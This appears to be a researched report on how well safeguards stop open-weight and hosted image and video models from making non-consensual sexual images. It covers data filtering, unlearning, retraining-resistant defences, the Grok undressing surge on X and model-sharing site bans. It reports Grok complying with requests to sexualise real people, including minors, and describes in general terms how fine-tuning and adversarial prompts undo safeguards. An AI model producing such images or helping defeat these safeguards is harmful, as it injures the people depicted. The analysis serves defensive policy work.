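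Better detection wouldn't have solved the problem. To imitate a perfect training-data filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen, because it first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 outputs showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models".

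That conclusion is a little too strong for nudification. A model can learn to draw a cartoon cat more easily than a convincing naked body, and the tests measured whether raters recognised the subject, not whether the picture would pass for a photograph. But explicit pictures are easy to find, and the researchers expect restoration to be even easier in larger and newer models. A skilled person could therefore probably restore a model's ability to generate nudity at modest cost, although this study did not test that.

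A developer could filter much more broadly. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose makers removed every picture of a person from its training data and then could not get it to draw people. This would prevent nudification by anyone unwilling to retrain the model, but few people want an image generator that cannot draw people. Even with the narrower filter, some models drew mothers as older women or were worse at drawing playgrounds, because pictures of both often include children.

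### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2

Very few users undid the filtering in Stable Diffusion 2, which is surprising if filtering is so easy to undo. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used LAION's scores to remove the kind of adult material it had used to train the 1.x versions. In July 2023 it released a larger model, SDXL, without explaining how it had handled sexual pictures. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used SDXL that the company had resumed training on them.

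They counted the fine-tuned models on Civitai that users had built on each version and reported the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models. Dividing the number of sexual models by this ratio gives the estimated number of non-sexual models.

| Version | Sexual pictures in training data | Sexual models | Sexual models per non-sexual model | Estimated non-sexual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
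| 2.x | Filtered by score | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Undisclosed, probably included | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Searches for sexual images on the site follow the same pattern. Three search terms returned at least 179,345 results for 1.x, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for 2.x.

The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 from 1.x to version 2, mostly because people abandoned version 2 for every purpose. Non-sexual models fell by a factor of about 81, even though a model for drawing landscapes or cars doesn't need pornography in its training data. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models fell by a factor of only about 2.5, which accounts for the rest of the drop. If version 2 had attracted as much non-sexual work as 1.x and kept its own ratio of 0.20, users would have built about 15,100 sexual models on it, 59% fewer than on 1.x. That would still be a substantial reduction,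 but much smaller than the drop in the raw counts.

These figures may mean that the filter was hard to undo. Users complained about the missing nudity, and one wrote that the model was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Enthusiasts had the skill to fine-tune it, as their work on 1.x shows, yet hardly any published a sexual version. The filter may also explain part of the fall in non-sexual work. If people who wanted sexual images made many of the community's tools and guides, other users had a reason to stay with the version those people preferred.

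The other reading is that users didn't need to undo the filter because they already had version 1 on their computers and it did what they wanted. Version 2 had other drawbacks. Another user called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", and it used a different text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in design or community preferences may have contributed.

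The laboratory results support the second reading, since they suggest that restoring a missing concept is fairly easy. The move to SDXL is some evidence against it, because it shows that users would leave version 1 for a newer model that suited them. But SDXL differed from version 2 in more than its training data, so the comparison can't show which reading is right.

Under either reading, the filter took away nothing that abusers already had. At most, it kept them from benefiting from a newer model for only about eight months, until the same company released SDXL. The failure of version 2 also gives other developers a commercial reason not to filter.

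### Training an ability out

In unlearning, the developer takes a model that can already draw nudes and trains it a little further to suppress that ability. This takes less compute than filtering, which requires training the model again from the beginning.

Most current image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little at a time, and at each step the model predicts which part of the picture is noise. To suppress nudity, the developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model and compares its predictions with and without the word "nude". The difference shows how the word alters the picture. The developer then trains the released model to alter it in the opposite direction. If ε stands for the unchanged copy's predicted noise, the new model learns to predict

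ε(no prompt) − λ × [ε("nude") − ε(no prompt)]

where λ sets the strength of the push. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use this formula, and other methods edit the weights more directly.

Unlearning works fairly well if nobody changes the weights. According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 137 of 200 test prompts, and five existing unlearning methods reduced this to between 7 and 35. One of them, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), failed on 9. When the researchers repeated each prompt 20 times with different starting noise, ESD produced nudity in 212 of 4,000 pictures, about one in nineteen, so a patient user would still have succeeded. The best of the researchers' own variants produced nudity in only 18, but the software that counted the failures had also guided its training, which may make the result look better than it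 is.

Unlearning is also imprecise. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) explains that a model uses some of the same visual features for harmless and sexual pictures, such as skin texture in portraits and nudes. Strong suppression of nudity can therefore spoil harmless pictures, while weaker suppression leaves more of the model's ability to generate nudity intact. An unlearned model may also block the words used in its training but still respond to an indirect description of the same scene.

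The larger problem for open-weight models is that the suppressed ability returns easily. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used ESD to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on 20 pictures in that style. The model relearned the style within 100 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. They concluded that retraining an ESD model was essentially the same as training an ordinary one. Explicit content also came back quickly.

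Suppressed content can even return by accident. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that fine-tuning on harmless pictures could bring it back, and warned that this affects companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The benchmark *SPQR* (2025) calls the problem "silent safety failure". Someone who fine-tunes a model on cartoons may see that the cartoons have improved, assume that everything else still works, and unknowingly publish a model that draws nudes again.

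### Unlearning that resists retraining

Li and colleagues measured this accidental return of removed concepts and tried to prevent it. They used several methods to remove the concept of a gun from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned each resulting version on four pictures of a dog, and tested whether it would draw guns again. They used a basic test and a harder one with adversarial prompts, which are designed to defeat unlearning.

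| Method | Basic test: success before | After | Adversarial prompts: success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE, their own method | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

These figures are for fine-tuning with DreamBooth. ResAlign, an earlier attempt (2025) at a lasting safeguard, simulated later fine-tuning while removing the concept. Fine-tuning did not always weaken the safeguards. In a second adversarial test, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24% after fine-tuning.

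Some attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words in a prompt to areas of the picture, hardly change when people fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes. If unlearning has altered these heads, later fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards their original behaviour, and the concept returns. In SHACE, Li and colleagues therefore leave the 30 most stable heads unchanged and alter the model elsewhere. When they removed the concept without protecting any heads, the success rate in the basic test rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning, compared with 6% for SHACE. They report that SHACE also works for nudity.

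This is an improvement, but it addresses retraining that undoes the safeguard by accident. All the retraining in these tests used subjects unrelated to the removed concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any comparable method offers a general guarantee when someone retrains a model directly on what its developer removed, which is what the maker of a nudification model would do. Their method could still reduce the number of unsafe forks that hobbyists release by mistake.

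Abdalla and colleagues developed GIFT to counter deliberate retraining. The method alternates between two kinds of training. On safe pictures, the model trains in the usual way so that it keeps its general skill. On sexual pictures, the training rewards bad predictions and also pushes the network's internal signals towards random noise. Disrupting these signals is necessary because a model that draws nudes badly can still retain information about nudity, which retraining could use.

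The test on sexual content used 40 explicit pictures, half to build the defence and half to attack it, with sample outputs checked after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The GIFT model gave noise or failed images when asked for sexual content but could still learn harmless subjects. An earlier defence, IMMA, also blocked the attack but damaged the model's ability to learn anything else.

Kamachee and colleagues cite this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps" of fine-tuning. The test stopped there, so it does not show how much retraining would break the defence. 2,500 steps is also not much work. Creţu and colleagues, whose team included Abdalla, ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes, and at that speed 2,500 would take about eight. The two set-ups differed, so this is only a rough guide, but it is far less work than training a model from scratch. An attacker could also use far more than 20 pictures.

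The experiments on painting styles show more clearly how GIFT fails. For about the first 600 training steps, it prevented the model from painting in Van Gogh's style. After that, the model began to reproduce the pictures in its new training set, but it still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. A nudification model has to work on photographs it has never seen, so one that could only copy its training pictures would be of little use. GIFT would therefore still protect people at this stage if it had the same effect with nudity and with larger training sets. Abdalla and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees immunity, and they tested it on one concept at a time.

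Work on video is at an earlier stage. *FADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method for video models and reports that it withstood four sets of adversarial prompts better than its rivals. The same attacks succeeded 1.3 to 1.7 times as often against the next-best method. But FADE's method relies on a router, a component that decides which of several LoRAs to apply, and the researchers did not test attacks on it. This gap matters for an open-weight release because a user who runs the model at home controls every component.

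### Open-weight video models and their safeguards

These defences can help only if the developers of popular models use them. Kamachee and colleagues counted Reddit results for ten video-model families, each with more than 10,000 recent downloads, as part of a search that also covered Civitai and a site that archives its models. The table shows each family's share of the ten families' sexual results, with its share of their non-sexual results in brackets.

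| Model family | Reddit, mentions | Civitai and archive, models | Civitai, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% (15.8%) | 62.0% (41.2%) | 94.1% (90.6%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (24.0%) | 7.8% (8.8%) | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (8.7%) | 15.9% (23.7%) | 4.9% (3.3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (10.9%) | 5.9% (2.5%) | 1.0% (6.1%) |

Wan leads clearly on Civitai, but Stable Video Diffusion is slightly ahead on Reddit. Wan made 94.1% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 90.6% of the others, so people there used it for nearly everything. The Reddit figures are better evidence of a particular link with sexual content, since Wan's share was two and a half times as large on the sexual forums as on the general ones. Some of the search terms, such as "Wan" and "Cosmos", were short or common words and may have picked up unrelated posts. The comparison also excludes videos that people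 make by adding animation tools to still-image generators.

These counts are a weak proxy for abuse because they include cartoons, imaginary people and adults who agreed to be depicted. Kamachee and colleagues used the proxy because searching for abusive material raises legal and ethical problems. They acknowledge that some models specialise in cartoon characters, though they saw no sign that the leading video models did. The Stable Diffusion comparison has the same weakness, since an unknown share of the 37,075 sexual models had nothing to do with real people.

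Cui and colleagues examined actual abuse, so their study provides a partial check on the proxy. Wan also led in their 4chan data, where it accounted for a larger share of videos of private individuals (70.7%) than of celebrities (61.0%). But Hunyuan came second with only 7.3%, so Stable Video Diffusion must have had a smaller share, despite having the largest share of sexual results on Reddit a few months earlier. The proxy was therefore right about the most important model but misleading about the next. The two studies also covered different communities, and preferences may have changed between them.

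Wan's popularity is awkward for supporters of filtering, because its developer, Alibaba, says it filtered the training data. The technical report's only sentence on the subject says that the company scored all the data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate. Users have nevertheless fine-tuned Wan to make sexual videos. The filter may have been too loose to have much effect. Or it may have worked until users trained the model on what was missing. They had more reason to do that than with Stable Diffusion 2, because Wan offered them better video rather than another way to make still images. If the filter did work at first, Wan would be strong evidence that people will undo a filter when the model is good enough to justify the effort.

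Other developers disclose even less. The table sets out which safeguards Kamachee and colleagues found mentioned for the ten families.

| Safeguard | Families that mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual training data | Wan, in one sentence; CogVideoX, by email only |
| Unlearning or resistance to retraining | None |
| Testing for sexual output | Cosmos; CogVideoX, by email only |
| Testing again after fine-tuning | None |
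| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Banning intimate imagery without consent in the licence | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

A developer that mentions no safeguards may still have used some, because the researchers read only documents in English and several of the developers work in other languages. But the most common safeguard in the table is a licence condition, which a company has almost no way to enforce against someone who runs the model at home. Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty about Wan and its rivals by fine-tuning their own models on sexual pictures before release and publishing how long the models took to learn to produce them.

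## Whether safeguards work when a company runs the model itself

Users can't alter a hosted model, so an abuser can only keep trying different requests, and the operator can cut those attempts short by closing the abuser's account.

### What an operator can check

If the man with his colleague's photograph uploads it to a hosted image editor and asks for a nude version, the operator can scan his request for sexual terms or the names of public figures. It can also inspect the photograph and stop the edit if the picture shows a child, or if it shows a real person and the request is for less clothing. If the model still makes the image, a classifier can check it before he sees it, which can catch a request he has worded innocently. Stable Diffusion's users switched off the same kind of filter, but this one runs on a machine the user doesn't control.

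The operator also knows which account sent each request, so it can suspend repeat offenders and report crimes to the police. It can quickly tighten any of these checks for every user.

OpenAI combined most of these controls in DALL-E 2 in 2022. It filtered training data and prompts, checked finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Users had to verify an email address and say how they intended to use the model. Outside testers looked for weaknesses, and OpenAI kept updating the system after release. Researchers still produced some sexual images, but no large-scale abuse of particular people became known.

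That record is encouraging, though nobody outside OpenAI could see what users requested. Abusers also had little reason to persist with DALL-E 2 once Stable Diffusion appeared four months later. And DALL-E 2 worked mainly from written prompts, which made it less suited to faking images of a private person than a tool that edits her photograph.

### Grok before the restrictions

Grok was such an editor. Anyone on X could tag its account in a reply to a woman's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture in the same thread. xAI had already added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website in August 2025. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) analysed 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from X between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people, and 53% of the images showed someone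 in minimal attire, usually a woman. Users could get these images with plain requests, without defeating any safeguard.

On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December through 8 January. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days, so output rose about fourteenfold.

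There are three estimates of how many of the pictures were sexual. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. It counted 12,995 sexual images in that sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Genevieve Oh, an independent analyst, downloaded every image that Grok posted in reply to users during one hour each day and ran software on them that detects nudity and undress. NBC News published Oh's figures in *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*.

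| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Women only | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Men, women and children; includes swimwear | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| Oh | One hour on 7 January | Nudity or undress that the software detected | 7,751 | 7,751 |

Oh's figure was the highest that NBC News reported, but probably not the true peak, since the other two estimates imply higher averages over the whole period. The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. None of the three methods could establish who had consented, so the totals include some pictures that were not abusive. They also include many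 that were degrading but not nude.

Fortune (2026) reports another of Oh's counts: Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours, while five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79. The count covers only published images, and nudification tools deliver theirs privately, so it does not show that Grok made more images than the commercial tools did.

The surge is still good evidence that more people make sexualised images when it is easier to do so. Nudification sites were available throughout, and most offered a few free images. Yet a great many people started only when they could do it for free, in an app they already used, and could see others doing the same.

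### What changed on X in January

On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* reported at the time that the limit had gaps. But NBC News found that morning that the reply account had also largely stopped making sexualised images of identifiable people. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

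By 13–14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10%, according to AI Forensics. A paywall reduces the number of images but doesn't necessarily change what they show, so the lower share suggests that xAI was also blocking content. The blocking probably began before the announcement, because the share had already dropped by then.

The combined effect was probably large, although nobody has published a full count for the following weeks. Verified accounts, which on X are mostly paying subscribers, had made 22% of the images before the limit. If they had kept making images at the same rate, the paywall would have cut the total by 78%. The drop in the share to 10% would then have removed about four-fifths of the remaining minimal-attire pictures, bringing the overall fall to roughly 96%. This estimate is rough, since some free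 users may have subscribed and subscribers may have wanted different pictures.

Requests also fell, but this is weaker evidence that the safeguards worked. ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from the end of December to 11 January, and by March the monthly count had fallen to about 15,000. People may have stopped asking because Grok refused, or because the craze had passed and press coverage had declined. ISD's count of news items about synthetic NCII rose from 3,307 in December to 18,510 in January, but ISD gives no figures for later months. AI Forensics' result is less affected by this problem because it measures what Grok produced, and the share fell while the scandal was still at its height.

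The new safeguards did not remove pictures that were already online. In late March, ISD could still find sexualised images on X that Grok had generated in December.

#### Pressure from governments

X announced its wider restrictions on 14 January, after two weeks of mounting pressure. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. By 12 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had begun a formal investigation. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Three US senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps were still available when NBC News reported the request.

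This sequence does not prove that governments caused the change, since victims and users were also protesting. But the improvement came within days, which suggests that xAI could have blocked most of these images earlier. The developer of an open-weight model could not have blocked them at all.

### The app and the website

The restrictions applied only to Grok's public account on X. On 9 January NBC News tested Grok's app, its website and a separate Grok tab inside X, using photographs of a clothed person who had agreed to the test. Grok still put people into swimsuits and underwear, and none of the three required payment. Almost two weeks later Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

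The private images were also more explicit. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the material showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians. This indicates what Grok could produce, but not how often people used it that way. AI Forensics blames a gap in European law for the uneven restrictions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks it creates, but the Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps. A company could therefore satisfy regulators by restricting only what appeared in its public feed.

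Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test that nine reporters ran after X announced the restrictions. They gave Grok photographs of clothed friends and colleagues, and some prompts warned that the person had not consented or would feel humiliated. According to TechStory, Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first batch and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. The Independent reported that Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything or the difference was random, and with so few prompts it could easily be chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and Grok did not produce any.

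These failure rates and the improvement on X can both be true because the two studies measured different things. AI Forensics measured the share of revealing pictures among everything Grok posted publicly, while Reuters measured how often Grok carried out a request that was meant to be abusive. Revealing pictures could become much rarer in Grok's public posts even though a determined user still succeeded most of the time.

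### Grok in late 2026

Some sexualised images also still appeared on the public account. Months after the January pledge, NBC News found dozens of sexualised Grok images and videos of real people that users had posted on X in the previous month. They showed women, many of them singers or actors, in towels, sports bras and tight costumes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered similar findings. Reporters who search by hand will miss some images, so "dozens" is a minimum, but it is far below the millions of early January.

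On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, Silverman (2026) reports Oregon's claim that Grok lacked standard protections, including adequate testing before release and filters on prompts and outputs. The company replied that it screens every prompt, checks every image and takes action against offending accounts. It blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company's account poorly describes December 2025, when AI Forensics found that simple requests succeeded, but it could be true of the current system.

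The states allege in a lawsuit that Grok can still make these images and gives users instructions for getting around its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No independent test from autumn 2026 appears to settle whether this is true.

Oregon's complaint also casts doubt on how well xAI used its knowledge of its customers. From 2025 the company sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases, but fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. xAI did sue one user in July 2026, accusing him of making child abuse images with Grok (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

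### Other hosted services

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Grok's failures were therefore an avoidable result of offering image generation to the public.

The rivals' perfect score applies to ordinary requests from journalists, and people who try hard to defeat safeguards sometimes succeed. In early 2024, Microsoft changed its Designer image generator after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread from 4chan to X. Cui and colleagues saw 4chan users get around the restrictions of general-purpose services in a few cases in 2026.

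Reuters also did not measure how many harmless requests the three services refuse. A company could pass the test by refusing to edit any photograph of a person, which would also block legitimate users such as swimwear shops. Even Grok's narrower rule was hard to define. After 14 January, Grok mostly refused to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

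There are few comparable tests of hosted video generators, such as Google's Veo, but the 4chan data offer indirect evidence. Two open-weight models, Wan and Hunyuan, produced about 74% of the videos there, so hosted services produced at most about a quarter. Hosted services may matter more among people with less skill.

A company that runs the model on a server can refuse nudification requests, but it has to be willing to. Nudification sites are not, and most of the hosted editors that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face also complied with such requests.

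### Where refused users go

If everyone whom Grok refused downloaded an open-weight model instead, its safeguards would move the abuse without reducing it. Nobody has measured how many did. ISD's traffic figures for nudification sites cover December to March, but ISD published the total as a four-month average, which would hide any rise after 9 January. Cui and colleagues began collecting posts on 27 January, after X had restricted Grok, so they can't compare their data with an earlier period. Open-weight models dominated their data, but experienced 4chan users may have preferred those models before the restrictions.

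How people used Grok suggests that many had no close substitute. They were mostly replying to other people's posts, and ISD found that public humiliation was a common motive for such requests. A model on a home computer can make a more explicit picture, but the user would have to post it beneath the woman's photograph himself, from his own account, and risk losing that account.

A man who wants a nude picture of his colleague for himself can use a nudification site, which is easier than learning to run Stable Diffusion. A refusal from Grok stops him only if he can't easily find such a site or decides not to look for one.

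## Whether model-sharing sites can stop the spread of abusive versions

Model-sharing sites are the easiest place for home users to get models and LoRAs. A site that deletes such a file restricts what people can do with a model, as a developer would, but it can't recall copies that people have saved. The sites also depend on card processors and computing suppliers, which can press them to change their rules. OctoML, a supplier to the model-sharing site Civitai, ended the relationship after 404 Media investigated the nonconsensual sexual images that people were making on the site.

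### What the sites held

Until May 2025, Civitai was the main public source of LoRAs of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected every model on the site that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between November 2022 and December 2024. They found 34,439, nearly all of the roughly 35,000 models in their study. Four-fifths were tagged as LoRAs, and users had downloaded the models a total of 14.9 million times. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups.

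Those hundred models accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads, so removing only the most popular files would have left most downloads unaffected. The supply was more concentrated, since only 2,804 accounts had uploaded any of the models and one had uploaded 975. Tips for the entire collection came to about $1,500, which suggests that few people made the models for money.

The count includes models that nobody used for sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures and relied on the tags that uploaders chose. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy", and fewer than 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. Not everyone depicted was a celebrity. More than a thousand models had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000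 followers there.

The count also leaves out models with no "Celebrity" tag, privately shared models, and fine-tunes that improve nudity in general without depicting anyone in particular. Most importantly for nudification, it leaves out image editors, which can make a nude image of a person from a single photograph, without a LoRA trained on that person.

To compare sites, Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux and picked out those that depicted an identifiable person.

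| Base model | On Civitai | On Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) |
| Flux | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |

The comparison between sites is rough because the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs and the two samples had different minimum numbers of downloads. The figures for Flux are more informative. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of the new Flux LoRAs in the sample depicted real people. Users moved to the better base model within months, even though they had thousands of Stable Diffusion LoRAs to choose from. This supports the argument that a developer's choices about a new model matter even when older models remain available.

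At that time, Civitai's rules covered the sample images on a model's page but did not clearly forbid models of real people. Civitai could enforce rules when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making photorealistic pictures of children.

### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

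In spring 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also demonetised content depicting real people and made it harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the new rules to pressure from payment companies, but the rules did not satisfy the site's card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users on 20 May that the processor would stop serving the site on 23 May. The processor left a day early, without warning. Users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for Buzz, the on-site currency they spend to generate images.

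Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), also dated 22 May, announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people, famous or not, even if the content was not sexual. It described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the site had to finish within the week. Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files.

Civitai also cited new AI regulation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law that same month. But the Act doesn't prohibit the distribution of models. The deadline in Civitai's notice came from its negotiations with payment companies, so they are the likelier reason that the site acted that week and that its ban was so broad.

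Because the ban was broad, it also removed two models of Vladimir Putin that people might have used for satire, which is the kind of loss civil-liberties groups predict. But a narrower rule would have been hard to apply, because the same LoRA can put a person in a clown suit or a pornographic scene, depending on the base model and the prompt.

Other sites faced the same pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a rival that also lets people generate images, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities in July 2025. Model developers also had some influence over Civitai. When Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content from 31 July, Civitai stopped offering the company's core models in its own image generator, as its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy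 Change* (2025) announced. The licence condition thus affected a company that ran the models as a service, though Stability AI could hardly enforce it against someone using them at home.

Civitai told users in May that card payments would return in June. Its ban on models of real people seems to have lasted, since researchers writing in 2026 still treat it as the site's policy and Civitai does not appear to have announced a reversal.

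### The copies on Hugging Face

Users had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May to save the models, and they stepped up the effort when Civitai announced the ban. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that, as a result, more than 5,000 of the models Civitai had deleted were on Hugging Face. 404 Media found them using a list of at least 50,000 deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

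About one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative site, within two months. The true share that survived is certainly higher, since people also kept private copies and exchanged files in other ways. But the copies were much harder to find than the originals. Uploaders had given them uninformative names, so a search for an actress would not have turned them up, though someone who knew about the archivists' separate index could still locate them. The ban therefore did little to hinder people already in that community, but it made the models much harder to find for a newcomer who would once have typed a name into Civitai's search box.

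Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still there, including one meant for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. The company told Transformer that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report such content. After Transformer sent it a list of links, it removed some of the models but not all. It did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material, though banning so few would have taken little effort.

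It is unclear whether Hugging Face's rules prohibited the files. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause in its content policy against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover any LoRA of an unwilling person. When 404 Media read the policy in July 2025, it found a ban on sexual content made without consent but nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people. A revision may explain the difference, because Hawkins and colleagues cite a 2023 version and a later one is dated April 2025. The policy still carried that April date in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

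### A 4chan thread after the ban

The best evidence on what users did next comes from *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 9 June to 21 November 2025 and draws on all 282,154 comments in a recurring 4chan thread devoted to synthetic NCII, plus 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums for sexual AI content. Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan posts by hand, and software labelled the rest. In a check against 200 other posts, the software identified mentions of files and tools well but was less reliable at identifying what a poster was trying to do. The researchers analysed only the text and did not look at the images.

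About 12% of the comments mentioned something useful for making or sharing fakes, most often LoRAs (13,834 mentions) and base models (10,009). Three-quarters of the requests for these resources were for tools that let users generate images on their own. Guides linked at the top of each new thread led to 156 LoRAs depicting 141 famous women and no men. The guides also explained how to train a LoRA, and one user wrote that he had followed the instructions to make one of every girl he knew. Many of the guides had disappeared by the time the study came out.

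Mentions of resources rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have displaced file-sharing onto 4chan. Some of the conversations support this. In July, one user said the group had been forced to make new LoRAs privately since the ban.

The monthly counts are much weaker evidence. Collection began 18 days after Civitai's notice, so nobody knows how often the thread mentioned LoRAs before the ban. June's figure also covers only 22 days. If the researchers plotted plain monthly totals, a constant daily rate would have produced a 41% rise from June to July without any displacement. Displacement would also probably have shown up before July, because people who had lost access in late May had reason to look elsewhere at once. Tensor.Art's restrictions in July or excitement about a new model could also have caused the rise.

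A rise in mentions is also hard to interpret. It could mean that more files were changing hands on 4chan, or that more people were asking for files they used to download without asking. For example, the user who complained about the ban added that he could not find LoRAs of two other celebrities, and his post counts as resource activity even though it describes a shortage.

#### Skill as a limit on supply

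The thread's unanswered requests suggest that copies of the files were not enough for many people. Of 26,523 requests, 983 (3.7%) drew a reply that contained an image or a resource. Requests for someone else to make an image were fulfilled least often, in 62 of 17,702 cases. Of the other 8,821 requests, mainly for files or information, 921 succeeded, or about one in ten. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives slightly different totals for requests and the software may have missed replies. Success was far more common on the board that Cui and colleagues studied, but most requests went unmet there too.

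If the re-uploaded models had made production easy, fewer people would have needed to ask. Those who asked probably lacked skill, suitable hardware or the patience to learn. This counts against the idea that everyone who loses a convenient source moves to the next one. It doesn't show that Civitai's ban reduced the number of fakes, because requests may have gone unanswered at the same rate before the ban.

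Losing a LoRA is a minor inconvenience for skilled users, who can train a replacement. Hawkins and colleagues found a tutorial that advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a good consumer graphics card. The ban mostly affected people who downloaded LoRAs and could not make their own.

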